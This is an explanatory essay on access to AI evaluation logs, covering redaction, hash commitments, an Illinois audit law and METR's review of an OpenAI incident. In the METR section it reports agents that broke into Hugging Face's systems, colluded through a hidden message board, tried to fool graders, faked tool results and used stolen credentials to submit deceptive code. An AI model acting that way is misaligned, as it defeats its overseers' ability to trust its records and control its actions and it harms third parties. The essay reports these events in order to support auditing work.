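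The strength of the cost objection depends on what the evaluator has to do. The item-level paper points out that the model's answers already exist, so nobody has to run the model again. The evaluator has to convert, check and upload files. Redaction takes far more work, because someone has to find what needs removing. A person spending five minutes on each of HAL's 21,730 attempts would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. A model could do a first pass at much lower cost, but it would miss some things.

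Logs also expose evaluators' mistakes, which gives evaluators a reason to withhold them that they are less likely to mention. HAL's openness drew criticism that a leaderboard with private records would have escaped. As long as release is voluntary, it penalises the more open organisation. This is a good argument for Kirgis and colleagues' position that developers and major leaderboards should release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary.

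### What each kind of access lets a reader check

The choice is wider than publishing everything or nothing.

| Option | What the reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | the arithmetic, the grading and the agent's behaviour | that the log is complete and genuine |
| Redacted logs | the arithmetic, and the grading where its inputs remain | that the missing passages wouldn't change the conclusion |
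| Delayed release | everything, but only after the delay | the whole result until then |
| Random sample of transcripts | the grading and behaviour in the sample | that the selection was random, and the exact score |
| Gated access | everything, for readers with permission | for everyone else, the judgement of those readers |
| Auditor's statement | who did the audit, its scope and its findings | nearly everything else |

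This list omits a useful minimum, which is a file with one row per attempt that gives the task number, the run and the verdict. For Systems A and B, the file would have 100 rows. Readers could use it to recalculate every summary figure and compare the two systems task by task. It would contain no text from the test, and so no questions, personal details or prompts, so few of the objections would apply to it. But readers couldn't use it to check whether the grading was right or see how the agents behaved.

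Redaction should preserve what the grader and the reader need. In the flight-change example, an evaluator could replace the customer's name with "Customer 12" throughout and keep the steps in order. If the evaluator deleted the message asking for confirmation because it contained a name, nobody could tell whether the agent had asked too late or not at all. The evaluator should therefore mark each cut and state its length and the reason for it. Redaction may also make a log impossible to re-grade, so the evaluator should try re-grading the redacted log before publishing it.

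Delaying publication of the logs suits a benchmark that its owners already plan to replace. The item-level paper suggests an embargo of, for example, one evaluation cycle, with the date announced in advance. But people decide whether to buy or release a model when its scores come out, so a log published a year later can correct the historical record but comes too late to inform those decisions.

How a sample is chosen matters as much as its size. A random sample can put a limit on how common a problem is, but 60 transcripts chosen by the developer show only that the developer could find 60 good ones. After the developer has fixed the list of attempts, an outsider should randomly choose which ones to include.

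Gated access means showing records only to named or vetted readers under agreed conditions. Kirgis and colleagues offer it as their main answer to worries about contamination and trade secrets. The item-level paper describes a light version, in which researchers register, accept rules on use and redistribution and, where necessary, prove their identity. It notes that privacy and licensing restrictions still apply after registration.

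Whoever controls access to the records can abuse that power by admitting only friendly readers or by forbidding readers to publish criticism. The conditions of access should therefore be public, including who chose the readers and who could veto their findings.

An auditor's statement gives readers a summary in place of the log. It can still be valuable, depending on what the auditor did. Readers can tell what was checked from "We recalculated the score from all 500 attempts and read 60 at random," but not from "We reviewed the evaluation."

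### HAL's encryption without secrecy

HAL's log protection falls between open publication and gated access. Liu counted 380 encrypted archives on Hugging Face. The decryption script on HAL's website contains a fixed passphrase, so anyone can open the archives without asking permission.

The encryption would not keep the records secret, but it reduces accidental contamination. A program that collects web pages for training data would normally store the archive as scrambled bytes, from which a model can't learn any airline tasks. To get readable text, someone has to run the script on purpose, which is almost no extra work for an auditor.

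Encryption doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the logs, or an agent that finds both the archive and the decryption script during a test. It also stops working once somebody posts a decrypted copy. Because anyone can open the archives, the method is unsuitable for personal data or dangerous content, which need real access control.

### Committing to a private log with a hash

An evaluator who can't publish a log can still make it hard to change later without detection by using a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing even one letter of a log gives a completely different value. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

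The procedure is short:

1. The evaluator finishes the run and saves the log.
2. The evaluator calculates the hash of the exact file.
3. The evaluator publishes the hash with the summary, and gives a copy to someone independent, who records the date.
4. Later, an auditor receives the log, calculates its hash and compares the two values.

If the SHA-256 hashes match, the auditor has the same file the evaluator had on the day of publication. Finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts by any known method. A dishonest evaluator might instead prepare two logs with the same hash in advance, one flattering and one accurate, but that would take about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer. Older methods such as MD5 don't offer this protection, because people can now easily make two different files with the same hash.

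A hash doesn't reveal the contents of a long transcript, but it can give away a short file. A list of ten verdicts has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions, so a reader could calculate the hash of each one and see which matches. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the hash prevents this. The evaluator keeps the string with the log and gives both to the auditor.

#### Showing a few attempts from a private log

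If the whole log has a single hash, an auditor needs the whole log to check it. An evaluator who wants to show only some attempts can hash each transcript together with its own random string, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one value remains. The evaluator then publishes that value and the number of attempts.

To prove that a transcript belongs to the log, the evaluator shows the transcript and one neighbouring hash from each level. For 6,390 transcripts, the number in UK AISI's review, that means 13 hashes. An auditor can therefore choose 60 transcripts at random after publication and check that the evaluator hasn't replaced any of them, without receiving the other 6,330.

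A similar method protects a log while the evaluation is running. The harness includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one and regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. If the evaluator later deletes an early failure, the hashes after it no longer match those the outsider holds. Engineers call this tamper-evident logging because it makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

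#### The limits of a matching hash

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the evaluator committed to it. The log could still be incomplete; for example, the developer of System B could publish a hash of only its best run. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to register the planned number of runs beforehand and account for all of them afterwards.

The log could also be wrong from the start. HAL's airline records contained zeros for attempts that the grader never checked, and a hash would have preserved those zeros. The evaluator could still lose the log or refuse to show it, and nobody could recover it from the published hash.

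A log can also stop matching its published hash for legitimate reasons. Inspect overwrites the file when an evaluator excludes an attempt, and converting a log from .eval to .json changes its bytes even if the content stays the same. The evaluator should therefore keep the original file and publish a second hash for the new version, with the reason for the change.

### Legal duties to keep records and to show them

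The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes a duty to keep records, which ensures that the evidence exists, and a duty to show them, which determines who may see it. Neither duty gives the public a right to evaluation logs.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, and that it goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Act as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement.

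The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. These provisions give a company that buys a customer service agent no right to see how often the agent mishandles refunds, so the company would have to ask for those records in its contract.

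For the companies it covers, Section 10 of the Act treats different records differently:

| Record | How long the developer must keep it | Who gets to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit report | as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | the public and the state get a redacted copy |
| Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | the auditor |
| Results of assessments of catastrophic risk | no period given | the public gets machine-readable summaries by the time the model is deployed |
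| Evaluation logs | no period given | the auditor, if "reasonably necessary" |

The last row shows a gap. An auditor checking whether a developer made a misleading claim about a test could reasonably ask for the transcripts, and the developer would have to provide them. But Section 10 sets no explicit period for keeping transcripts, so they might no longer exist by the annual audit. The machine-readable summaries don't fill the gap, because being able to read a table of scores doesn't mean software can check it.

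As a condition of access, a developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second person to check the auditor's work. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would break the law or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The audit report must explain the auditor's method and what information the auditor reviewed, so readers should at least learn whether the auditor looked at the logs.

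The audit checks compliance with the Act. It does not check every score, so a developer that followed its own published safety procedures could pass even if one of its benchmarks had a faulty answer key.

A California bill on registering AI auditors became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes an enrolment process run by the state's Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for audits that state laws require. The final provisions may differ, since the bill changed after that analysis. A register can help a buyer find an auditor, but registration alone doesn't give the auditor access to anyone's logs.

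More rules may follow. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system is feasible.

### METR's access to the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the records. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows what gated access can achieve and where it falls short.

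Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators' two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had created, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

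METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a general way to fool the grader. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers. A score for each agent would not have revealed the communication between agents, the attack, or the reasons for it.

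#### How more access changed the evidence

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection was useful for studying the attack but could have missed agents that used the board for something else. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address, including some from the earlier set. METR says it substantially revised and expanded its report after each return visit.

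With two sources, METR could also test whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. METR could not have learned this from a hash, which can't show what is missing from a file.

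The agents had also tampered with some of the records. METR found fake tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. A hash calculated after the run would not have revealed the tampering, because the fake results were already in the transcripts.

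#### What METR could not see or publish

The Decoder summarises the access that METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation of this kind. OpenAI provided only part of it:

| Access METR wants | Access METR had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
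| Interview staff | spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the period METR investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure, but METR didn't investigate how they did it. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem were also out of scope.

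OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about the length of the transcripts and the training of the internal model. METR handled this well by telling readers on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

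The investigators also had limited time. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read most of the material. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis containing mistakes, some of which the investigators were slow to notice. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the agent that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis agents misled it on purpose.

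METR's findings on the number of messages and the existence of the attack therefore deserve more confidence than its explanation of the agents' motives. The first two rest on records that people could cross-check, while the explanation depends more on AI-written summaries of long chains of reasoning.

#### Voluntary or compulsory access

It is fair to object that an investigation isn't fully independent if the company under investigation sets the dates and has the last word on redactions. METR admits that a related pressure affected its judgement during drafting and editing, because it knew that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. It still stands by its conclusions.

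The voluntary arrangement had the advantage of speed. METR published its findings 44 days after the period under investigation ended, and OpenAI twice gave it more data than originally planned. The Decoder reports that narrow early investigations can get basic facts to the public sooner. But they are a poor replacement for a full investigation, and a company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone.

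The incident-reporting rules in Illinois wouldn't solve this. They require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, but the report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. To make investigations like METR's routine, a law would also have to require companies to preserve the transcripts and let an investigator choose which ones to read.

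### Access for each reader

The levels below apply when the evaluator has a valid reason to keep some of the log private. Otherwise, publishing the whole log is simpler and lets more people check it.

| Reader | Level of access | Condition that makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | the full log, with private test material where the work requires it | a record of who changed what |
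| Outside auditor | the full log and grading code, on the developer's premises if necessary | the auditor chooses which attempts to inspect and can publish the findings |
| Regulator | the full audit report, and the logs behind any safety claim on request | the developer has to keep the logs long enough |
| Academic researcher | verdicts for every attempt now; transcripts through registration or after an embargo | the release date and terms are public |
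| Executive | the summary and the auditor's main findings | someone on the staff can open the records and answer questions |
| Buyer | verdicts for every attempt, and redacted transcripts of tasks like the buyer's own | the contract guarantees access before the purchase |
| Journalist | the summary, verdicts for every attempt, the hash and the auditor's statement | the statement gives the audit's scope, who paid and what the developer could redact |
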